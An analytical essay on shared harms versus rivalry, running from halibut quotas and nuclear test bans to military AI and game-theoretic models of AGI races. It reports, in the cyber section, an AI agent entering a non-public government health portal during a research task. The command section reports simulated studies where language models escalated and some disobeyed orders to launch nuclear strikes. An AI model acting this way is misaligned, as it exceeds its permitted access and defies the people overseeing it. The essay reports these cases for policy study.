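Before 1995, regulators set a limit each year on the total catch of Pacific halibut off Alaska and closed the season when they thought the fleet had reached it. No boat had its own share of the limit, so any fish that one crew left in the water was available to the others. Owners competed to catch as much as possible before the season closed, and the more boats fished, the sooner it closed.

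The halibut season off Kodiak shrank from about 150 days in 1970 to less than 100 by the end of the decade, according to Pautzke and Oliver (1997) in *Development of the Individual Fishing Quota Program*. Later, crews caught the whole quota in two or three 24-hour openings, as Knapp reports in *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program*. Alaska's Commercial Fisheries Entry Commission notes that these openings could be dangerous for small boats in bad weather. Crews also lost gear on the crowded grounds, and processing plants received so much fish at once that they froze most of it and paid less, according to Szymkowiak, Marrinan and Kasperski in *The Pacific Halibut, Hippoglossus stenolepis, and Sablefish, Anoplopoma fimbria, Individual Fishing Quota*.

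In 1995 regulators gave each qualifying boat owner a permanent share of the fishery, based on past landings. Owners could land that percentage of the catch limit each year. In southeastern Alaska, where the 1995 limit was 9 million pounds, an owner with 0.1% of the shares could land 9,000 pounds. Owners could not land more by fishing faster. Under this system, the season ran from 15 March to 15 November, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Season Dates for Fishing under the Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program* (2024).

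The North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Twenty-Year Review of the Pacific Halibut and Sablefish Individual Fishing Quota* (2016) gives these figures for the fleet:

| | 1992–94 average | 1995 | 2003 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of possible days fished** | 1% | 72% | 72% | 68% |
| **Catch limit (million pounds)** | 47.1 | 37.4 | 59.0 | 16.0 |
| **Catch landed (million pounds)** | 48.2 | 32.3 | 57.4 | 15.8 |
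| **Active boats** | 3,350 | 2,060 | 1,336 | 920 |

The old cap had nearly worked, since the fleet exceeded it by only about 2%. Most of the waste came from the race, in effect a fixed-prize contest in which owners spent money to win larger shares of a catch that their spending could not enlarge. The quotas ended the race, but the Council reports that biologists have found no direct link between the quotas and the size of the stock.

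Between 1995 and 2003, the number of boats fell by about a third even though the catch limit rose by more than half. Owners no longer needed a boat each to compete for fish, so many shared a vessel and pooled their quotas. Some boats probably left later because the catch limit fell sharply after 2004.

Dividing the catch was much harder than capping it. Pautzke and Oliver describe fourteen years of argument, often between long-established fishers from Seattle and newer ones from Alaskan ports. Crew members, processors and future fishers received no shares, and many owners received too little to make a trip worthwhile. Small coastal communities then lost shares as holders sold them or moved away, and in 2004 regulators began letting some communities buy shares of their own.

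The argument over limits also made the race worse while the argument lasted. Owners expected a record of past catches to earn them a valuable permit, so more boats entered the fishery to build up that record. In 1983 the White House budget office rejected a three-year ban on new boats, partly because the ban would not solve excess investment. The office noted that speculators had been arriving since regulators first discussed limits in 1978. The eventual rules counted only landings up to 1990. Any limit based on past use gives people an incentive to use more before the limit takes effect, and rival states respond to that incentive too.

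### Fallout: a race that damaged a commons

When a country tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere, it alone learned how to improve its weapons, but the fallout spread to everyone. Between 1945 and 1980, countries carried out 543 such tests, with a total yield equal to 440 million tons of TNT, according to the UN radiation committee's *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*. The committee estimates that about 85% of the fission debris dispersed around the world and the rest fell near or downwind of the test sites.

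People in the continental United States received an average dose of about 0.7 millisieverts from American, British and Soviet nuclear tests conducted elsewhere. The CDC compares this to two or three years of external radiation from natural sources. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) cites a tentative estimate that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

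Concern about fallout put pressure on governments to stop testing nuclear weapons, but their military advisers thought mainly about the rivalry. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the United States could achieve or keep its superiority "only through an energetic test program in all environments".

The two sides had already tried restraint without a treaty. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958, and in August the United States offered to stop for a year if the others did. All three nuclear powers then hurried to run more tests before talks began at the end of October, much as boat owners had hurried to build up catch records. The moratorium lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. The United States followed within weeks, and the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. According to the State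 Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a Soviet negotiator said his country could not let the United States keep its lead.

### Three inspections or seven

Both governments said they wanted to ban all tests. Atmospheric explosions were fairly easy to detect from a distance, but an underground explosion could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. In 1958 experts from both sides concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton, and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. That still left many tremors unexplained, and the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* suggested that these might lead to as many as 100 demands for inspection a year.

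The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some of these tremors. At first it asked for 20 visits a year, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified events on Soviet territory. By early 1963 it was asking for seven and the Soviet Union was offering three (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Burr and Montford report that President Kennedy would have considered six or even five if the two sides could agree on how the inspections would work.

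A rough calculation shows how much the four extra visits might have helped. Suppose there are 100 unexplained tremors a year, ten of them secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test. They would catch at least one test 27% of the time with three visits and 53% of the time with seven. If there were only one secret test, their chances would be 3% and 7%. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but neither three nor seven visits could have guaranteed catching a single small test. Daley describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept.

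A misunderstanding made agreement harder. In late 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean informally discussed the number of inspections with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviet side concluded that the United States would accept two to four, and Nikita Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to agree. Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten.

Khrushchev called more than three visits a year to check tremors tantamount to spying, and later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". An inspection that reassured the United States about testing could also have shown it how far ahead it was. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of two or three visits.

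According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the negotiators then left out underground tests, which removed the need for inspectors. Within weeks, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater.

### What the Partial Test Ban changed

The treaty ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests. Japan's Ministry of the Environment reports that the average annual dose from tritium, one of the radioactive substances in fallout, peaked in 1962 and had fallen to about 1/700 of that level by 1999. Some of that drop came from natural decay, but continued testing would have added more tritium.

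France and China did not sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, and China did not stop testing in the atmosphere until 1980. Their refusal did less damage than a few herders could do by refusing to join a grazing limit, because the grass that other herders spare gives the holdouts a reason to add animals. Cleaner air gave France and China no extra reason to test, so their testing could continue without cancelling out the reduction in fallout that the superpowers had achieved.

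The superpowers continued their rivalry through underground tests. American officials began preparing larger ones in August 1963, the month they signed the treaty, and the Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on condition that testing continue. EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* says that underground testing increased afterwards. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop their arsenals by making underground tests routine. It also removed the most visible reason for public alarm about testing, which may have made a complete ban less urgent.

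Radioactive gas and dust from both superpowers' underground tests still sometimes crossed borders, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013). The treaty prohibits underground explosions that spread radioactive debris "outside the territorial limits" of the country responsible, according to the Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. But the superpowers agreed informally not to criticise each other in public. Each would have had to answer for its own leaks, and neither wanted to endanger the treaty over a small part of the original harm.

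### Destroyed satellites

The ban on nuclear tests in space protected satellites as well as people. In July 1962 the United States had exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The explosion left a belt of radiation around the Earth that damaged several satellites, including Ariel 1, Britain's first.

A country can also destroy a satellite with a missile, which the treaty does not prohibit. The fragments travel at several kilometres a second and can wreck any spacecraft they hit, including those of the country that fired. How long the fragments stay in orbit depends mainly on their altitude, because the thin air at lower altitudes slows them until they fall and burn up.

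| Test | Approximate altitude | Fragments large enough to track | How long they lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China, 2007** | 860 km | More than 3,000 | Most still in orbit after 15 years |
| **India, 2019** | 280 km | About 130 | Nearly all gone within two years |
| **Russia, 2021** | 480 km | More than 1,500 | Most gone within about two years |

All three countries showed that they could hit a satellite, but India chose a low target and left far less debris. The United States had destroyed one of its own satellites at an even lower altitude in 2008. Even a government that insists on a real collision can therefore reduce the lasting harm by choosing a lower target. After the Russian test, the seven people aboard the International Space Station, two of them Russian, had to shelter in their docked spacecraft.

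In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of this kind of missile. That December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on other countries to make the same commitment. China and Russia voted against and India abstained. More than 35 countries had made the pledge by 2024, but those three had not. The resolution is not binding, and no treaty bans the tests.

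A ban on destructive tests is much easier to design than a ban on the ability to destroy satellites. Radar operators in several countries can see a satellite break into hundreds of pieces, so verifying a test ban doesn't require inspecting missile bases. The ability is harder to define. In 2008 the United States destroyed a satellite with a modified missile-defence interceptor, so a ban on the ability would have to restrict weapons that countries keep for other purposes. It might also have to cover satellites that can manoeuvre, since an operator could steer one into another.

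A test ban also lets governments keep much of what they want, because they can still fire a missile at an empty point in space, or past a satellite without hitting it, and learn a good deal about how well the missile works. As with underground nuclear tests, the military programme can continue with less damage to everyone else.

China and Russia objected that the American proposal left countries free to develop and deploy these weapons. The objection is correct, and the United States gave up little by promising not to repeat something it had already done. But China and Russia had also destroyed satellites, so they too would have given up little by making the promise. Each side tends to favour rules that restrict the other more, and China and Russia have instead proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space. The United States rejects it because it would not cover ground-based missiles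 and has no adequate means of verification.

### When rivals can separate the harm from the advantage

A simple example shows why these narrower agreements are possible. Suppose two states each plan a weapons test. A dirty test does 2 units of harm to each state, while a clean test does none but costs its owner 3 units more. Both kinds of test are equally useful, and the two states gain the same military strength, so those gains cancel.

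| | B tests cleanly | B runs a dirty test |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests cleanly** | −3, −3 | −5, −2 |
| **A runs a dirty test** | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma about pollution alone. The states can improve their results from −4 to −3 by agreeing to test cleanly, without deciding who should be stronger. They still need to be able to detect dirty tests, because each would gain 1 by cheating.

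The agreement is harder to reach if clean testing favours one side. Suppose it shifts the military balance by 2 in A's favour, so that if both test cleanly, A gets −1 and B gets −5. Their total is then −6, compared with −8 if both run dirty tests, but B would do better to refuse because it gets −4 from dirty testing. A could win B over with a concession worth between 1 and 3, as the United States did in 1922 when it agreed not to fortify its Pacific bases. Without a concession, the shared harm continues because ending it would weaken B relative to A.

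China was in roughly B's position in 1963. It had not yet tested a nuclear weapon, whereas the three powers that negotiated the treaty had tested hundreds. Kennedy wanted the treaty partly to press China to give up its programme, and Chinese leaders saw it as directed against them. Although the existing nuclear powers could see the treaty as protection from fallout, China could see it as an attempt to keep it behind. The following year, China carried out its first nuclear test, in the atmosphere.

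Rivals also cannot separate the two when the danger comes from the military capability itself. Missiles accurate enough to destroy an enemy's missiles in their silos may give their owner an advantage, but they also give both sides a reason to fire first in a crisis. Rivals found a cleaner way to test nuclear weapons, but there is no safer version of this capability. To reduce the danger, they have to limit the missiles or make their own forces harder to destroy, which returns them to arguing about the military balance between them.

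A ban on destructive tests would not necessarily protect satellites in a war. A government that shot down an enemy's satellites would be seeking a military advantage, and the debris would be a side effect. A country might even see an advantage in the shared harm if it expected to lose less than its rival. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, which Russia denied. A nuclear explosion in orbit could damage every country's satellites, including Russia's, but the United States and its allies depend on satellites more.

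## What militaries gain from AI over rivals, and what danger they share

The nuclear powers could cut fallout and keep testing because underground tests served much the same purpose while releasing less radioactive material into the air. Whether rivals can do something similar with military AI depends on its use, which can range from steering a small drone to advising a commander. The table sorts four uses by the tests that separate a commons from a contest. It leaves out whether the parties could divide what is at stake into secure shares, because they couldn't in any of the four cases. An advantage over a rival, such as greater speed, can't be split between the two sides.

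| Use | Wanted without a rival? | Advantage sought | Harm to both sides or to others | Rival's likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drone autonomy** | Very little | Hitting targets despite jamming, with fewer soldiers at risk | Attacks on the wrong people, and cheap designs that armed groups can copy | Matches it and builds defences |
| **Target selection** | Very little | Finding and striking targets first | Civilian deaths, and fighting too fast to call off | Speeds up too |
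| **Cyber operations** | Yes, for defence against criminals | Access to a rival's systems | Damage to systems that everyone uses, and accidents that look like attacks | Attacks more and repairs more |
| **Command and nuclear decision support** | Some, for example in planning supplies | Quicker and better-informed decisions | A war that nobody intended | Speeds up, or puts its forces on higher alert |

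### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers the best evidence of how armies respond to each other's drones. In July 2026 President Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aimed to make 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). By October the defence ministry's procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*).

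Ukraine sets its drone targets relative to how many Russia has. *Ukrainian defense minister sets goals for 2027* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the minister wants more small attack drones than Russia has and several times as many long-range ones. Suppose Ukraine wants three times Russia's number and Russia wants to match Ukraine. If Russia has 1,000 drones, Ukraine wants 3,000. Russia then wants 3,000 as well, so Ukraine wants 9,000. No pair of numbers above zero satisfies both governments, and only a shortage of money or factories would stop the buildup. Ukraine is already short of money, since the minister said the army needed €150 billion for 2027 and had found €110 billion.

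The two armies also respond to each other's designs. Pilots steer most small attack drones by radio, so both armies learned to jam the radio link. Both then began using drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect, and drones whose software can track a target and steer the final stretch after the link fails. This software is spreading because chips are now cheap enough to put capable AI in every drone (Ferguson, 2026, *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*). Ukraine also builds interceptors to bring down the Geran, a Russian long-range attack drone. A foundation that pays for some of these interceptors told Powers's newspaper that each costs less than $2,000.

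The production totals do not separate drones that can steer themselves from those that a pilot flies all the way, so they do not measure how fast autonomy is growing. But Ukraine has a clear motive for adopting it, because it has fewer soldiers than Russia. Livingstone (2026) reported in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that machines increasingly hold Ukraine's front line.

A wartime build-up is weak evidence about peacetime limits, but governments at peace are reacting to this one too. *Ukraine's battlefield drone experience heads to America* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the United States has admitted that it makes millions fewer drones a year than Ukraine and wants Ukrainian know-how. In a December 2025 plan, the Pentagon aimed for 300,000 drones by 2027, 3% of what Zelensky says Ukraine makes in a year. Britain has signed a deal for Ukrainian battlefield data to help it develop AI-controlled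 swarms.

Drone autonomy is therefore close to a pure contest. Ukraine loses nothing when its drone hits a Russian truck, and would gain little from a drone that Russia could easily jam. But some harm reaches others. Nobody can call back a drone that has lost its link, even if the soldiers it is chasing surrender or a civilian walks into its path. Ferguson notes that the designs, explosives and open AI models behind these weapons are widely available, so armed groups could use them against either side.

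### Choosing targets faster

Ferguson reports that Ukrainian software finds Russian targets almost in real time from satellite images, drone video, mobile phones and hacked security cameras, and gives a figure of 180,000 military targets hit in May 2026. That is about 5,800 a day, or four a minute. If an officer took five minutes to check each one, this would take about 60 officers working eight-hour shifts, which any large army could find. The pressure to take people out of the decision therefore comes from lack of time rather than the number of targets. A truck may be under cover within five minutes, and an army that skips the check can hit it before then.

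Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, explains how the pressure to make decisions faster could leave both sides worse off. In 2016 Robert Work, then the American deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors let machines make decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad. If both sides automate, neither gains an advantage in speed, but both find it harder to limit or stop the fighting. Scharre compares this with stock markets, where automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes, but war has no regulator who can pause the fighting the way market regulators can pause trading.

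Speed gives a military an advantage only if its rival is slower, but the danger of losing control rises as both sides automate, whichever is ahead. Mistakes also harm civilians, who take no part in negotiations between the two armies. If 1% of 5,800 strikes a day hit the wrong target, there would be 58 mistakes a day, and doubling the strikes at the same error rate would double the mistakes.

### Cyber operations and the Medicare breach

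A government with no rival would still want AI that finds weaknesses in its own computers, because criminals look for them too. In August 2026 more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on targets such as hospitals and water treatment plants, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). KIRO 7 reported Senator Mark Warner as saying that an AI tool had broken into almost all of America's classified systems within hours. Warner attributed the claim to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which declined to comment. If the account is right, the tool would be as useful for repairing those systems as for attacking a rival's.

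An AI agent can also harm a country that nobody meant to attack. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal and reached files that were not public. This was a civilian case, and Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was doing a health research task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion, and said it had found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records.

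The company stood to gain from the research while Australia suffered the intrusion, much as a herder's neighbours bear most of the damage from an extra cow. Australia is an American ally, and its government did not treat the breach as an act of war. In a crisis between rivals, a military agent that strayed in the same way could do more damage. The targeted government could not tell whether anyone had ordered the intrusion, and might have to respond in far less than twelve weeks. The incident shows that an ordinary task can lead an agent into a foreign government's computers, though one civilian case is not enough to estimate how often military agents would stray.

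### Weaknesses in shared cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies described no immediate threat to the public and said that the newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, do not share the weaknesses. They withheld their methods and moved up the date for switching their own systems to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

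A state that alone knew how to exploit such a weakness could read its rivals' messages. But its own banks and ministries would be using the same mathematics, and would be exposed as soon as anyone else found the weakness. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that American, British and Australian agencies have all urged a faster move to the new standards. These standards protect a state without threatening others, as a battleship would, and rivals can adopt them too. They do not remove the whole advantage, though, because a state that has stored intercepted messages may still be able to read them.

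VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this research, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. The NSA disputes such reports, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. A pause would leave less to steal. But if two companies found weaknesses separately, a laboratory elsewhere could find them too, and a pause might make its search more rewarding because undiscovered weaknesses would stay unrepaired. When some held back, others would then have more reason to press on, as happens on a shared pasture.

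Secrecy is not always necessary. In July, Anthropic published AI-found attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, according to the company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), so publishing them helped designers without putting anyone at risk.

### Command and nuclear decisions

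The Pentagon wants to link its forces through a command system that can "sense, make sense, and act". AI would do much of the "make sense" step by sorting incoming information for commanders. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), one of the system's five lines of work is to integrate nuclear command and communications. This is far from letting software order a launch. But if the software misread a radar signal and its advice led to a launch, the resulting war could destroy both the country that built it and its rival.

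Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in a simulated world. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a later study of twelve models, some disobeyed orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes. Both studies used games whose rules were written by researchers, and the models were much older than those of late 2026. The results are a reason to test such systems thoroughly before using them for advice, but they can't be used to estimate the odds of a real war.

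A more ambitious aim would be to use AI to find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces before it could retaliate. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes an essay by James Fearon, who doubts that even far more capable AI would make such a strike reliable. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its networks, and the attacker could never rehearse against the actual target. Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that a government might attack first if it thought its deterrent was about to become useless, even if it was wrong. A state that boasts of being able to carry out such a strike therefore endangers itself, whether or not it can.

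### Does the spending amount to an arms race?

Scharre argues that competition in military AI is a security dilemma, not an arms race. The argument relies on Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, which requires rivals' military spending to grow abnormally fast at the same time. Normal growth was 4 or 5% a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeded 10% and could reach 25%. In fiscal year 2020, the United States spent about $5 billion on military AI research, or 0.7% of a defence budget of more than $700 billion.

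Spending has risen since then. For fiscal year 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, out of a national defence request of about $1 trillion. The two autonomy figures are not directly comparable, because the later one includes the drones themselves, but each is only about 1% of total defence spending. The whole 2026 request was 13% higher than the year before, while China's official defence budget grew by 7.2% in 2025. Only the US increase was above 10%, even before allowing for inflation, so Scharre's conclusion still holds by Wallace's test.

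But the test would miss a race in AI for years. If AI makes up 0.7% of a defence budget, doubling AI spending adds only 0.7% to the total, and two states could double it three years in a row without adding more than 3% to their budgets in any one year. Scharre also leaves out private investment, because most of it does not go into weapons. That was reasonable in 2021, but it is harder to defend now that commercial models have found weaknesses in cryptography. NSA analysts also had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 until the government restricted its export, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Total military spending, though a good measure of a race in battleships, is a poor measure of a race in software that companies develop mainly for other customers.

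Scharre's warning about testing does not depend on the definition. Fear of a rival could lead a military to field AI before it is safe, and militaries have cut tests before. The developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. They were under pressure from a funding deadline, not a foreign competitor, so the case does not show that rivalry leads militaries to cut tests. Miles Brundage, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, offers some evidence about the effect of rivalry, arguing that competition already leads AI companies to neglect safety.

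The Osprey's victims were American, which gave the Pentagon a strong reason to fix the aircraft. A military has the least incentive to test an AI system for failures that harm others, such as firing on another country's forces by mistake, because it might disregard those losses.

### Thin ice and Trojan horses

Katja Grace, who has surveyed AI researchers about the technology's risks, asks whether going fast benefits even the side that does it. In a classic arms race, one side could in principle get ahead and win, but with AI, Grace wrote in Time in 2023, "the winner may be advanced AI itself". She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person thinks it would be safer to sprint first because someone else might.

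Grace (2026) uses a second analogy, in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, to argue that people can be racing even when racing does not benefit them. Several cities are hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each hoping to get the treasure before its enemies do, but none knows whether its horse holds treasure or soldiers. The other cities' haste is no evidence of what is inside.

Whether governments need a treaty to limit advanced AI depends on whom it endangers. If it endangers only the country that adopts it, as the Trojan horse endangered only Troy, a government that understood the danger would hold back whatever its rivals did. But one country's AI might endanger every country, as one person sprinting across ice can drown a whole crowd. In that case, holding back alone may not be enough, and cautious governments would need an agreement with the others.

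Neither image fits the drones in Ukraine. An army that had waited for perfect software would have kept losing drones to jamming, and there is no sign that the drones threaten the side that launches them. Nuclear decision support is much more like the ice, since one side's mistake could destroy both. Grace's argument is strongest for AI that its owners cannot reliably control. The Medicare breach supports it only weakly because, although the agent went where it should not have, most of the harm fell on someone other than its owner. Grace also says that the right choice depends on whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster. For Ukraine, coming second could mean losing territory, whereas a country that had already replaced its vulnerable cryptography would lose little if a rival found the weakness first.

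### A general capability or a strategic race

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, object to treating AI as a weapon at all. They call it a general industrial capability that depends on chips, electricity and skilled people. The same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and inspectors have nothing to count. They conclude that the United States should move as fast as possible and deny advanced chips to China and its allies.

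Dodge and Hochberg are right that nobody can count AI in the way the Washington treaty counted battleships, and Scharre also compares AI to electricity. But some weapons that contain AI can be counted, as Ukraine's procurement figures show, and governments can limit conduct without counting anything, as they did when they banned atmospheric nuclear tests. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also requires officials to track where chips go. This is consistent with their argument, because a state can track a rival's chips without the rival's consent, but it means that governments can control some of what goes into AI.

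Ferguson, who invests in AI companies, gives a fuller account of why states compete. He argues that armies need AI because no human staff could manage hundreds of thousands of weapons a day or react in time to a mass attack. He expects military power to then depend on drone factories, AI systems, data from real combat and the ability to reorganise an army around them, which he thinks favours great powers. China's manufacturers may make 8 to 15 million drones this year, but the country has little combat data because it has not fought a war since 1979.

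Ukraine fits the part about reorganisation well, since its manufacturers work directly with front-line units and change their products within weeks. It fits the claim about great powers less well, because the smaller country has held off the larger one. Ferguson blames Russian incompetence and, in the 2026 war with Iran, an outdated American military. Both explanations may be correct, but if a great power's failures always count as mismanagement, no war could disprove the claim. European money also pays for many of Ukraine's drones, so the war is limited evidence of what a small country can do alone.

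Ferguson expects neither the United States nor China to accept broad limits on AI, but thinks they might still cooperate to prevent it from causing an accidental war. Safeguards differ in how much military advantage a country would have to give up. Both countries could require a person to approve any nuclear launch without limiting their drones or factories. But if a person had to check every battlefield target, the faster army would lose some of its lead and would want something in return.

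## Models of a race under a shared risk of catastrophe

Grace's image of a crowd on thin ice does not specify how thin the ice must be before stopping is the better choice. Several models bear on this question. Most concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental task at least as well as people, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. The models differ on whether rivals can stop, and a small example shows why.

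### A worked example

Suppose two states can each race to build a powerful AI system or hold back. Winning is worth 100 and losing 0. If both hold back, each gets 50. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Racing may cause a catastrophe, which lowers each state's payoff by 100, whichever state caused it. The probability of catastrophe is *p* if one state races and *q* if both do.

A state that races alone gets 100 − 200*p* on average, and its rival gets −100*p*. If both race, each gets 50 − 150*q*.

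| Risk if one races (*p*) | Risk if both race (*q*) | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | **0.2** | 80 | 50 | 20 | −10 |
| **0.3** | **0.4** | 40 | 50 | −10 | −30 |
| **0.6** | **0.9** | −20 | 50 | −85 | −60 |

When the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 or 0.2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing pays more whatever the rival does. At 0.3 and 0.4 it is a stag hunt. A state that trusts its rival to hold back does the same, since that yields 50 rather than 40, but a state that expects its rival to race also races, since that yields −10 rather than −30. At 0.6 and 0.9, holding back is better whatever the rival does.

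If the rival holds back, a state does better to hold back too when *p* is above one quarter. If the rival is racing, the state faces a risk of *p* even if it does nothing. By joining the race it gains

50(1 − *q*) − 100(*q* − *p*)

The first term is the state's even chance of the prize if there is no catastrophe, and the second is the expected loss from the extra risk. If joining adds no risk, *q* equals *p*, the second term disappears, and racing is better at any risk short of certainty. For example, when both risks are 0.9, a state gets −85 by racing and −90 by holding back. Making the catastrophe a thousand times worse would lower both payoffs equally and leave the gap at 5.

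Only the risk that a state itself adds can deter it from racing against a rival that is already racing. Suppose joining raises the risk of catastrophe from 0.3 to 0.4, and a catastrophe means a loss of 100. Joining then adds 10 to the state's expected loss, but the chance of the prize is worth 30, so the state races. It would hold back if the loss from a catastrophe were more than 300.

### Trading safety for speed

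*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and many later models build on it. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. Capabilities vary at random between 0 and *μ*, so when *μ* is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

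Suppose *n* teams compete and none knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level *s* slightly raises its chance of winning by 1/*μ* for each unit cut, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, teams take full precautions.

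When *μ* is 2 and the enmity *e* is 1, teams in a two-team race take full precautions, but teams in a five-team race choose a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity among the five teams reduces that chance to 20%.

In this model, more information makes disaster more likely. If the two careful teams each learn their own capability, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 33%, and if they also learn each other's, it rises to 42%. A leader that knows its rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. In the rocket experiment, students also struck less often when they could not see who was ahead.

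Armstrong and colleagues give teams no option to stop racing, so each team chooses only how much care to take. They also value a disaster at 0, the same as losing to a rival when enmity is at its highest. A team that still feared extinction more than defeat would take more care than their formula implies.

### When a larger catastrophe does not deter

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c*. A country at the baseline pace has a probability *x*, below one half, of still beating a rival that accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

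(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. With *A* at 100, *B* at 0 and *x* at 0.2, it comes to 30. Both countries accelerate if *c* is 20, but if *c* is 40, the game becomes a stag hunt, and a joint baseline pace is stable. But one accelerating country already imposes the whole of *c*, and the other adds nothing to it by accelerating too. Accelerating is therefore the best response to a rival that accelerates, however large *c* is.

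In a longer version of the game, the countries also earn returns from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives. If *c* is 20, a country nets 10 by accelerating alone. If AGI then has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the baseline pace is stable if it earns about 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 10 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder as AGI seems closer. However, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) suggests that risks that accumulate along the way could create conditions for cooperation.

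*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, the first state to deploy AGI pays a fixed cost and wins a prize if the system works as intended. If the system fails, both states suffer a catastrophe. Suppose the system is 80% likely to work, the prize is worth 20, deployment costs 8, and a catastrophe does 100 in damage to each state. The leader's expected payoff is 16 − 20 − 8, or −12. The follower's is −20, because it faces the same expected damage and wins nothing. Each state therefore does better by leading than by following, even though the leader expects a loss.

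With these numbers, leading beats following whenever the prize is above 10, but is worth doing for its own sake only when the prize is above 35. Tan calls the range from 10 to 35 the "suicide region". If the harm from the catastrophe doubles, the upper limit rises to 60 while the lower stays at 10, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

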